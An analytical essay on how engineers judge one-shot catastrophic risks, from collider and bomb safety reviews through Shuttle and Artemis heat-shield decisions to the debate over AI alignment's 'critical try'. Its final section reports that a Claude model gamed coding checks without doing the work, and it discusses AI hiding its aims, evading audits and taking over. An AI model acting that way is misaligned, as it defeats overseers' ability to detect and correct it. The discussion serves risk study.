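This was the same laboratory that had produced LA-602, working on a related problem with eight more years of experience. However, Bravo's designers wanted a best estimate of the yield, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger to find out whether ignition was possible even then. Exaggerating helps when inputs such as how often nuclei fuse are uncertain, but it does not account for a reaction that nobody has included in the calculation.

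### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used Castle Bravo as an example of a general problem. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants to know the actual risk must also allow for the possibility that it is not. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, $r_{\text{sound}}$ the risk of catastrophe if it is sound, and $r_{\text{flawed}}$ the risk if it is not. The total risk $R$ is then:

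$$R = (1-f)\,r_{\text{sound}} + f\,r_{\text{flawed}}$$

Each of the two risks counts in proportion to the chance that it is the one that applies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the calculated risk is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and the risk given a flaw is 1%:

$$R = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 10^{-5}$$

The total is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the analysts would do more good by looking for mistakes than by refining their calculation. Even if the refined calculation gave a risk of one in a trillion, or zero, the total would barely change.

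A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. Neither figure applies directly to a physics calculation that several experts have checked, but it would be surprising if fewer than one in a billion such calculations were wrong.

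The risk given a flaw is much harder to estimate. Most mistakes in an argument do not make its conclusion false, and some make the danger look greater than it is. Trinity was so far from being able to heat enough air that a mistake in LA-602 would have mattered only if it made the result wrong by an enormous margin. In their own example, Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 for this risk instead of 1%, which lowers the total to about one in a million. Nobody has data that could settle which figure is better, so the formula is more useful for showing what a tiny risk estimate leaves out than for producing a better estimate.

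When a calculated risk is one in a billion, any large error must be an underestimate, because the risk has almost no room to fall. If it were 50%, the error could lie in either direction. One objection is that this argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster and the two risks cancel. They admit that their own argument could be flawed too. But if their method raises a calculated risk from one in a billion to one in a million, even a 90% chance that readers should take the original figure at face value would only lower it to about one in 10 million.

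### Particle colliders

A particle collider smashes particles together at almost the speed of light. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State in 2000, and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth. One fear was that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. Another was that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. A third was that it might make empty space collapse into a more stable state in which life could not exist.

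The reviewers had a kind of evidence that bomb designers usually lack. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. These collisions are a natural version of the experiment. A thousand hours of testing reveal little about the next million, but the natural collisions have been happening for far longer than the decades a collider runs.

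The match is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon will probably be moving very fast and may pass through, whereas a collision between two opposing beams can leave its products nearly at rest. For RHIC, one group of physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets these collisions produced would slow down and end up inside newly forming stars, which would then explode. The group concluded from the number of exploding stars astronomers see that the chance of disaster was below two in a billion per year of operation.

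This argument took about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The argument did contain an error, though not in the arithmetic. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same whether such disasters were impossible or common. They used the Earth's age instead, because if planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. Their corrected limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year.

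Experts had relied on a flawed safety argument for five years, which supports Ord and colleagues' point. But the conclusion still held after the correction, and the new limit was lower than the old one. This is only one case, but it suggests that a flaw in such a review does not necessarily mean much danger.

In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano reviewed the risk from black holes at the LHC without relying on a single chain of reasoning. They first argued that, according to several physical theories, tiny black holes would evaporate at once. In case those theories were wrong, they argued that a stable black hole would probably keep an electric charge. The Earth would have slowed and trapped charged black holes made by cosmic rays long ago, so its survival would count as evidence that they are harmless. Finally, they considered black holes that were both stable and neutral. Either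 these would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, but astronomers can see white dwarfs far older than this would allow.

The later arguments are designed to hold even if the earlier ones fail, which makes the review much more convincing than one long calculation. The arguments are not fully independent, because the same two people wrote them all and could have made the same mistake in each.

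Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but did not publish a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a probability of less than $10^{-40}$ in a talk at Oxford. The paper objects that when a calculated probability is this small, the chance that the calculation is wrong is far greater. The objection is fair, since no human argument is reliable enough to support such a number.

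Ord and colleagues praised the thoroughness of the LHC review but did not think it should settle the question. Suppose society would accept a risk of 1,000 deaths on average. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had properly argued for a figure that low. This seems a little harsh, because the evidence from white dwarfs is a reason to expect no disaster even if physicists are wrong about black hole evaporation. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but it probably would have done so even if the risk had been one in a million.

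It also matters who reviews the risk. Mangano worked at CERN, the laboratory that built the LHC, and few people outside particle physics could check his calculations. Ord and colleagues warn that people who hope for a particular answer, whether protesters or advocates, may unconsciously build a model that gives it. They recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two repeatedly criticise each other's work. This resembles the Red Teams that the Drell panel wanted for nuclear weapons, although it would be hard to find qualified people for a collider's Red Team who have no stake in the results. The evidence from nature is less vulnerable to this problem, because astronomers with no stake in a collider can check the ages of white dwarfs.

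## How spaceflight uses margins, failure analysis and formal review

Collider physicists could cite cosmic rays as a natural precedent, but spacecraft have none. Engineers usually cannot reach a spacecraft after launch, so they have to find its faults on the ground. Space agencies have attempted this for hundreds of missions and lost some of them, so spaceflight has a much fuller record than bombs or colliders of how well engineering works when it has to be right the first time.

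### Requirements and safety factors

A project begins with written requirements for what the spacecraft must do and survive. Mistakes are easy to make where one team's work has to fit another's. In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because a contractor's program reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while the navigators expected newton-seconds, as the specification required. Nobody had properly checked the program against the specification. The probe came in too low, and the Martian atmosphere destroyed it.

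Engineers also have to decide how strong each part must be. They start from the limit load, the largest load they expect the part to meet in its life, and multiply it by a safety factor. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) sets minimum factors for metal parts, which depend on whether engineers test a separate copy or the part that will fly. Suppose that a strut has a limit load of 10,000 newtons, about the weight of a small car:

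| | Testing a separate copy | Testing the strut that will fly |
|---|---|---|
| Must not break below | 14,000 N (factor 1.4) | 14,000 N (factor 1.4) |
| Must not bend permanently below | 10,000 N (factor 1.0) | 12,500 N (factor 1.25) |
| Test load | 14,000 N (factor 1.4) | 12,000 N (factor 1.2) |

Engineers can load a copy of the strut to 14,000 newtons because the copy won't fly and can be damaged. The flight strut must stay undamaged, so they test it only to 12,000 newtons and rely on calculation for higher loads. For rockets and crewed spacecraft, NASA normally tests a separate copy.

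Engineers then express any strength left over as a margin of safety:

$$\text{margin of safety} = \frac{\text{load the part can bear}}{\text{limit load} \times \text{safety factor}} - 1$$

If the strut would break at 15,400 newtons, its margin is 15,400/14,000 − 1, or 10%. A part with a margin of zero still passes, because the safety factor is already in the formula.

These factors are low because every extra kilogram of structure takes the place of fuel or instruments. By comparison, De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times its working pressure. Spacecraft designers use larger factors where they know less. For glass in robotic spacecraft, NASA requires a factor of 3, or 5 if the glass is unpressurised and engineers have analysed it but not tested it. The European standards body ECSS (2019) sets separate factors for how well a mathematical model represents the hardware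 and how mature the design is.

NASA sometimes lets a metal structure fly without a strength test, but only if it has a larger safety factor and the engineers have a reason to trust their analysis. For example, the design might be simple with well-known loads, or it might closely resemble a structure that passed its tests. Airliner manufacturers rely on the same kind of resemblance when they base a new model on an old one.

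### Failure analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through a design part by part, listing the ways each part can fail and working out what each failure would do to the rest of the spacecraft. A fuel valve, for instance, can stick open, stick shut or leak.

NASA used failure analysis to classify Space Shuttle parts by what could happen if they failed, according to a National Academies committee that audited the Shuttle after the Challenger accident. A part belonged to Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and to Criticality 2 if it could end the mission. An R after the number meant that the part had a backup. NASA put the dangerous parts on a Critical Items List. Its policy was not to fly with such parts, so managers had to grant a waiver for each one, based on a written explanation for keeping it.

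In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Joe Sutter, a former Boeing design chief who sat on the Challenger commission, said that the failure of any one of several hundred parts could destroy the Shuttle. He said that an airliner has a backup for virtually every part.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Boyer, 2017) shows how much common-cause failures reduce the value of backups. When NASA lacks better data, it assumes that 4.7% of a valve's failures are common-cause failures. Two valves that each fail once in 1,000 times would then fail together about once in 21,000 times, rather than once in a million as they would if they failed independently.

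### The James Webb telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope, launched on 25 December 2021, had to fold up to fit inside its rocket. It then had to unfold on the way to an orbit 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut could repair it. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, parts or steps with no backup, most of them involved in the unfolding. If each had a chance of failure of one in 1,000, independent of the others, the telescope would have had a 71% chance of working. At one in 10,000 each, it would have had a 97% chance:

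$$0.999^{344} \approx 0.71, \qquad 0.9999^{344} \approx 0.97$$

Engineers could not run every part thousands of times to prove such rates, so they tried to find faults by recreating the conditions of flight. They shook the hardware and exposed it to noise as loud as a launch. In 2017 they cooled the telescope and its instruments for about three months in a vacuum chamber in Houston. They practised unfolding the sunshield, five thin sheets the size of a tennis court. The sunshield tore during one practice, and in 2018 screws and washers came off its cover after a noise test.

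All 344 worked in space. Webb cost about $10 billion and launched more than a decade later than NASA first planned. One success cannot show that the risk was small, but some faults that engineers found on the ground could have crippled the telescope, so the testing deserves some of the credit.

Webb's builders also had the Hubble Space Telescope as a warning. The instrument that guided the polishing of Hubble's main mirror had a lens 1.3 millimetres out of place, so the makers polished the mirror precisely into the wrong shape. Two cruder instruments had revealed the error, but the makers trusted the more precise one. Astronauts fitted correcting optics in 1993, which was possible only because Hubble orbits close to Earth.

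### Mars Observer

Engineers can reproduce the cold of space in a vacuum chamber, but they cannot speed up the effects of a long journey. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The spacecraft was about to pressurise its fuel tanks. Controllers had ordered it to switch off its transmitter first, to protect the transmitter from the shock of the valves opening, so they received no data about what happened next.

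An investigation board thought the most likely cause was that small amounts of oxidiser had leaked past valves during the eleven-month journey and condensed in cold pipes. When the system was pressurised, the oxidiser would have met fuel, reacted violently and burst the pipes. The design came from Earth-orbiting satellites, which pressurise their tanks soon after launch, so a slow leak would hardly have mattered.

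Engineers might have found the leak by leaving the valves in the cold for months. But they could not have reproduced the whole journey, with its weightlessness and uneven temperatures, and even an approximate test would have taken eleven months. NASA could survive the loss, but without data from the last minutes, investigators could not confirm which lessons to draw from it.

### Software checks and Viking 1

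NASA has its most important software checked by analysts who, much like Sandia's safety department, are outside the project and have their own budget. The Shuttle also had some protection against design mistakes, because four of its computers ran the same program and a fifth ran one that a different company had written.

Orr (2015) reviews Shuttle software errors that endangered crews and cites a NASA estimate for the first flight, which put the chance of a fatal software error during ascent at one in 600 and the chance of a fatal accident from any cause at one in 12. Nobody can estimate software risks very well, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that software was far from the Shuttle's biggest risk.

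Operators can also correct software after launch, as long as the spacecraft can still receive commands. The Viking 1 lander reached Mars in July 1976 for a mission of about 90 days and was still working more than six years later. In November 1982 controllers sent it new instructions for charging its ageing batteries. The instructions overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and NASA never regained contact. Controllers knew what they had done wrong, but they could not correct it without the antenna. Some writers on AI risk use such probes as an analogy.

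### Reviews and the Challenger launch

A project also has to pass formal reviews. At the preliminary design review, engineers show that their design can meet the requirements, and at the critical design review they show that it is ready to build. Before launch, managers and contractors hold a flight-readiness review, where they certify that they have fixed or accepted every known problem, so the safety of the flight depends heavily on which problems they are willing to accept.

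Each of the Shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings in every joint to stop hot gas escaping. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but gas eroded one on the second flight, in November 1981. In December 1982, three years before the joint failure that destroyed Challenger, NASA's failure analysis moved the joint from Criticality 1R, for parts with a backup, to Criticality 1, for parts without one, because the second ring might not seal if the first failed. A few months later NASA granted a waiver that let the Shuttle keep flying with the joint as it was. From 1984, engineers found O-ring damage after most flights.

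Reviewers accepted the damage because tests showed that a ring could lose about three times as much rubber as it had on the worst flight and still seal. Some people called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, disagreed. He argued that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load that should not have cracked it at all, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers have misunderstood something.

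The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Each time reviewers accepted some damage, they came to expect it, so they compared the next case with that damage instead of the original design. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, and had documented and analysed the damage at every level of review. Many people had believed that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

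On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the rubber rings in the booster joints might seal too slowly in the cold. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was below freezing. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. Including the flights without damage would have made the pattern much clearer, because rings were damaged on all four launches below 65°F (18°C) but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

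This meeting does not fit Vaughan's account well, because some engineers plainly did not think the risk was normal. She argues that NASA's culture required numbers and the engineers had mostly judgement. That convincingly explains why they lost the argument, but it also shows that managers had reversed the burden of proof by making the engineers show that the launch was unsafe. The Drell panel, by contrast, later wanted people who called a nuclear weapon safe to prove it.

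### Columbia

The Columbia accident followed most of the same pattern. The Shuttle's requirements did not allow debris to hit the orbiter during launch, but foam had been breaking off the external fuel tank since the first flight. In 1989, NASA's *Mission Safety Evaluation*, which officials used before each flight, listed a large hole in a tank's foam as an anomaly. As orbiters kept returning safely, managers increasingly treated debris damage to them as something to repair between flights.

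On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing and made a hole in it. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry and the orbiter broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The accident board, which Vaughan advised, saw many of the same causes as in the Challenger accident.

NASA then added inspections in orbit, ways to repair the heat shield and plans to rescue a stranded crew. Dissent also became more visible. *Space Shuttle*, a Space.com article from 2006, reported that the agency's safety director and chief engineer had voted against launching Discovery that year. NASASpaceflight's *NASA balancing the risk matrix* (2006) describes a dispute over how to classify the risk from the remaining foam. Rating a catastrophe "probable" meant that NASA should expect to lose an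 orbiter and its crew during the rest of the programme, which counted as unacceptable. The chair of one review board recommended "infrequent" instead. NASA launched and the crew returned safely, but one flight was not enough to show which rating was right.

### The Shuttle's estimated and actual risk

NASA's managers told Feynman's commission that the chance of losing a Shuttle was about one in 100,000 per flight, a figure that Big Think cites as an example of overconfidence. Engineers thought the chance was closer to one in 100. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights would have been about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39% by the engineers'.

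The engineers' figure fits the whole programme, but it was much too low for the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, worked backwards from the risk model that NASA had after 30 years of flying, to find how dangerous the Shuttle had been at each stage. The table compares some of the results with other estimates:

| Estimate | Risk of losing the Shuttle and its crew, per flight |
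|---|---|
| Managers before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers before Challenger | 1 in 100 |
| Limited NASA assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| In hindsight, first flight | 1 in 12 |
| In hindsight, just before Challenger | 1 in 10 |
| In hindsight, last flights | 1 in 90 |
| Actual losses, all flights | 1 in 68 |

The Shuttle's risk had risen slightly by the time of the Challenger accident on the 25th flight, probably in part because NASA had removed the ejection seats after the four test flights. The redesign after the accident cut the risk by about 40%, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). The risk later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam and more debris began to hit the orbiter. Duffey's curve, in which accident rates fall smoothly with experience,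 describes this history poorly. Boyer observes that the risk fell only after something had failed and engineers had fixed it.

The hindsight figures also come from a model. If the risk was one in 10 or one in 12 per flight, the chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss was about 8–12%. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may exaggerate the early danger.

John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme at its end, said "there was no way to know at the time" how high the risk had been (Pearlman, 2011, *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*). He was partly right, since Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before Challenger the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment could have found. Such an assessment would still have given about one in 50, which was too low but high enough to discredit the figure of one in 100,000 that some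 people believed. NASA also knew that the O-rings were eroding, even if nobody could have calculated the exact risk.

### Flying a crew on Artemis II

In 2022 NASA's Artemis I mission sent an Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew. Orion's heat shield uses Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away slowly during re-entry. The shield came back with pieces of char missing in more than 100 places. Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA's Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places* describes a 2024 report which warned that the debris could also damage the parachutes.

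Orion had returned by dipping into the atmosphere, rising again and then making its final descent. During the milder part of this "skip", the Avcoat was hot enough to produce gas but not hot enough to form the porous char that lets the gas out, so pressure built up and cracked the material. NASA had tried to reproduce the skip before the mission, but at much higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight. A harsher test is cautious only if harsher conditions always do more damage, and here the extra heat formed porous char, which let the gas out and hid the problem. De Havilland's overload test had hidden the Comet's weakness in a similar way.

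By the time NASA announced the cause in December 2024, engineers had already fitted Artemis II, which would carry four people, with the same kind of heat shield. Replacing it would have delayed the flight by at least 18 months, according to Estado de Minas' *Após retorno a 2.200 °C, escudo térmico da Orion passa por análise* (2026). NASA kept the shield and shortened the skip during re-entry.

NASA did not repeat the uncrewed flight. Engineers relied on laboratory tests, including blasts of very hot gas, and on evidence from Artemis I. The more permeable parts of that flight's heat shield had not lost char in the same way, as National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, was not persuaded and accused NASA of "playing Russian roulette" with the crew, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering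 reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*.

The crew landed safely on 10 April 2026. NASA (2026) later counted nine places with char loss, against 103 on Artemis I. The landing alone proves little, since even a very dangerous flight will probably end safely. The lower count is better evidence, because if NASA had understood the cause, a shorter skip should have led to much less cracking, and it did. But this supports NASA's explanation of one fault and provides little information about undiscovered ones. NASA also knew about the cracking only because it had flown Artemis I without a crew.

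Artemis III, due in 2027, has a heat shield of more permeable Avcoat, but the mission will stay in low Earth orbit, so its capsule will re-enter more slowly than one returning from the Moon. Unless the plans change, the new material will first be used for a return from the Moon on Artemis IV, with astronauts on board.

### Learning by losing rockets

Rocket builders have usually expected to lose some early vehicles. Benjamin and colleagues cite 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999. In the programmes they examined, the chance of a loss typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each fault that a failure exposed. The American Thor rocket failed in five of ten launches in its first year. Engineers replaced Thor's unreliable parts when they developed Delta from it, and Delta had far fewer unexpected problems at the start.

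In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely explain why new rockets tend to fail more often than risk assessments predict. The assessments typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have removed its early faults.

Losing rockets is an acceptable way to learn when nobody is aboard and the builder can afford another. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets before the fourth reached orbit in 2008, and has since lost several prototypes of its much larger Starship in test flights.

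Most other crewed spacecraft flew uncrewed first, but the Shuttle needed pilots, so it had to work the first time. Two astronauts flew it on its first trip to orbit, in April 1981. The flight succeeded, though NASA later rated it as a one-in-12 risk. Space agencies come closest to getting engineering right the first time with probes and telescopes, which often get only one launch, but even Webb's builders had learned from Hubble's flawed mirror. Some of these missions still fail, as Mars Observer did.

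## Whether advanced AI will allow learning from failure

NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993 and later sent other spacecraft to Mars. After a failed critical try with AI, the AI itself would prevent a second attempt. Most pessimists and optimists about AI accept that such a try may come. They disagree mainly about how much people will have learned by then and whether those lessons will still apply.

### The one-try argument

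Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, is the best-known proponent of the argument that humanity gets only one try. In 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster, and MIRI, a Californian research institute he co-founded, hosts a version of it. The list is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue goals that people would accept. The core of the argument has four premises:

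1. Developers will eventually build AI that could defeat any human attempt to correct it.
2. Until then, they can safely test only weaker systems, or systems that have no real opportunity to take control.
3. Some of what they learn from these tests may not hold once an AI has both the ability and the opportunity.
4. If such an AI then acts against people, nobody will be able to repair the mistake.

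The methods for making AI safe will therefore have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tested them, but this doesn't mean they will probably fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since a drinker killed by poison could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. The one-try argument is alarming only if there is also some reason to think the methods might not work.

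Yudkowsky's standard for success is not high. In the MIRI version of the list, he says he would accept a powerful AI that did something useful enough and had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks people could solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries. Researchers built neural networks around a complicated function called the sigmoid for decades before they found that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better. Yudkowsky expects people to face the critical try before they have found the equivalent simpler method.

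He doubts that lessons will carry over mainly because developers cannot train an AI on its most dangerous behaviour. They train a system by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, which is impossible if a bad output kills the person marking it. They therefore have to train in safe conditions and hope that the resulting behaviour holds in dangerous ones.

An AI might also learn to hide its aims in order to pass its tests. Yudkowsky suggests guessing that, as AI becomes more capable, this problem will appear after about half of the others. The remaining half would then first appear in systems that could already be deceiving their developers. Researchers can try to provoke these later problems early, in weaker systems, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones and find solutions that still worked in the more capable systems.

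In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe this as a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "after", when it could do both.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, says that experiments before the critical try do teach people something, though critics have often taken him to mean that they teach nothing. He writes that Mars Observer would have failed much sooner if NASA had known less physics and had not flown earlier probes. NASA's knowledge was useful but not enough to prevent the failure. He also thinks that the ability to make corrections does not remove the problem, since the Viking 1 lander could accept new software until an update disabled its antenna.

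His longest example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its borders from 1929. The French had learned a great deal from the First World War, and in his view the forts would easily have won that war. They left the forested Ardennes lightly defended because they thought an army would need at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week. In 1940 the Germans got through faster, and France fell before it could use the lesson. The French could learn from losing a skirmish, but not from losing the whole war, because they had no second try. In the same way, a shoe company can redesign a bad shoe many times but has only one chance to stay in business.

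Yudkowsky thinks that AI tests resemble real use even less than a spacecraft's ground tests resemble space. Lending somebody ten dollars shows little about whether to trust them with a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten.

These examples show that a project can fail despite a lot of preparation, but they are little evidence of how often that happens. Germany also had only one try at crossing the Ardennes, and it succeeded. Yudkowsky accepts that most space probes succeed. He says this is because good engineers attempt only what they understand extremely well. In his view, aerospace engineers would refuse to apply their methods to a contagious virus that reverses ageing, because nobody knows what a working one would look like. He thinks people understand ageing much better than the inner workings of a language model, so building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable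 than any human, should be even further out of reach. His pessimism depends more on this claim than on the lost spacecraft, which are no evidence for it.

### What earlier systems could teach

Paul Christiano, who had previously led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the critical try, but he expects them to learn a lot from experiments and failures beforehand.

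Christiano argues that developers do not need to jump from a weak system to a very strong one, because they can keep training and testing it as its abilities gradually increase. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because training favours systems that do impressive things. He thinks that before an AI can design molecular machines, people will have seen other AIs do something slightly less impressive. He expects AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

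Christiano also responds to the worry that some problems will first appear after AI learns to deceive. He argues that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, deception will be fatal whatever the later problems are. If they solve it, they can see the later problems and study those too. The later problems therefore add less to the danger than Yudkowsky's list implies. This is a good reply, as long as researchers can tell whether they have solved deception or only stopped detecting it.

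Christiano's most important concession is that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the market will not force them to solve it before it is too late. An airline that ignores a fault eventually loses an aircraft, but an AI company might keep growing for years while ignoring one. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

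Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued the opposing view in a reply to Yudkowsky's 2026 post. He accepts that there will be critical tries and sees some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, but he thinks work with weaker AI can change that chance substantially. Such work includes studying the weaker systems, getting them to do useful safety research, and making society harder to attack. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how similar those systems are to the next ones. Marks complains that Yudkowsky describes ways such work could fail without addressing the best reasons to expect it to succeed.

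In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Boaz Barak (2025), a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, objects to the sharp line between before and after. AI has improved quickly but continuously, and its skills develop unevenly, so he expects no single moment when it becomes superhuman. He also expects society and its defences to improve with AI's help. He finds it very unlikely that AI systems would do everything else imperfectly but hide their intentions perfectly until they could take over. He expects failures of growing size along the way, which would give humanity many chances to learn, but he fears that people might explain them all away.

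Yudkowsky answers that even if AI progresses continuously from a safe condition to a fatal one, lessons learned in the safe condition still have to hold in the fatal one. That is true, but small steps can make them more likely to hold. If each generation of AI closely resembles the last, developers get something like the design stability that helped airliners. Barak also accepts that AI systems could cause an extinction-level event if they become deeply integrated into infrastructure and all turn malicious at once.

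A reply under Barak's review describes when the gradual approach would fail. Suppose AI systems above some level of ability can reliably hide bad intentions, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers would then catch and study only systems below the level needed to hide, and their methods would have to work on systems far above it. The systems they caught might also be unrepresentative, because they would be the ones that were bad at hiding. If the two levels are close together, or if AI becomes able to take over before it becomes good at hiding, people have a much better chance of seeing the problem in time. Nobody knows which level comes first or how far apart they are.

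### The comparison with jet engines

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI will become safe the way jet engines did. TechSpot quotes him as saying that worrying about human-level AI now is like worrying about turbojets in 1930, before anyone had invented them. Engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable. He said that if people realise an AI design is unsafe, they can simply not build it.

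In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun mocked the idea that developers would build something like the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it, and hope it didn't explode. He added that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. TIME inserted a note about the trial and error behind aviation's safety record.

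LeCun is right that we can infer little from a list of imaginable disasters about what competent engineers will build. But the history of the transatlantic jet gives his argument little support. The first transatlantic jet passenger service, in 1958, used a redesigned Comet. De Havilland would not have built the original if it had known the aircraft was unsafe, but its tests had not revealed the danger. Jet travel became safe because people survived to investigate its failures, and the dispute is about whether they will survive a serious AI failure.

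### Catching misaligned models

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a plan for learning by trial and error with AI of roughly human-expert ability. Under this plan, developers train a model and then audit it in several ways, such as testing its behaviour and examining its internal workings. If they find a sign of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They repeat this until the model passes the audits, then release it gradually and keep watching for signs that they missed.

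The plan does not require a deep theory of alignment. Anthropic expects early work on advanced AI to resemble today's machine learning more than aerospace engineering, with developers having little confidence in advance that a particular training method will succeed. The company proposes to accept this uncertainty and concentrate on catching errors. For example, while training Claude 3.7, it found that the model sometimes cheated on coding tasks by passing the automatic checks without properly doing the work. The company partly fixed this by adjusting the training.

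Anthropic acknowledges that repeated use of the same audits will select for models that can evade them. The danger depends heavily on how often training goes wrong in the first place. Suppose that a fraction $m$ of training attempts produce a misaligned model, that the audits catch a fraction $c$ of these, and that every aligned model passes. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, the chance that it is misaligned is:

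$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{m(1-c)}{m(1-c) + (1-m)}$$

If half of the attempts produce a misaligned model and audits catch 95% of misaligned models, about 5% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If 99% of the attempts produce a misaligned model, the same audits leave an 83% chance that the model that passes is misaligned. Developers would then need about 17 attempts on average to get a model that passes, so a long series of failed audits is a reason to distrust the model that finally does. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If retraining also teaches the model to pass audits without fixing the misalignment, the risk is higher.

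Anthropic wants about half a dozen largely independent audits, and thinks that no model of human-expert ability could evade them all. The audits' reliability, like that of redundant hydraulic systems, depends on whether one cause could defeat several at once. Anthropic acknowledges that systems that reason much better than people may be harder to align and may find ways around the audits that no human tester would think of. It hopes to have trustworthy human-level AI to help with the research by then. That would help greatly, but the audits would first have to show that this AI is trustworthy.

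### Resilience and the power to take over

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply an argument close to Wildavsky's to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they say that nobody can predict the dangers well enough to rely on preventing them, and they would rather strengthen society's ability to withstand and correct failures. They are wary of restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because depending on a few developers would create more single points of failure. They also distinguish an AI's ability from the power people give it, and expect people to keep control over how much power it gets.

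Resilience could reduce the chance of a failure that removes people's ability to respond, but it would not help after such a failure. If defences are strong enough that no AI could defeat them, an AI's attempt to seize control would be a serious accident that people could learn from.

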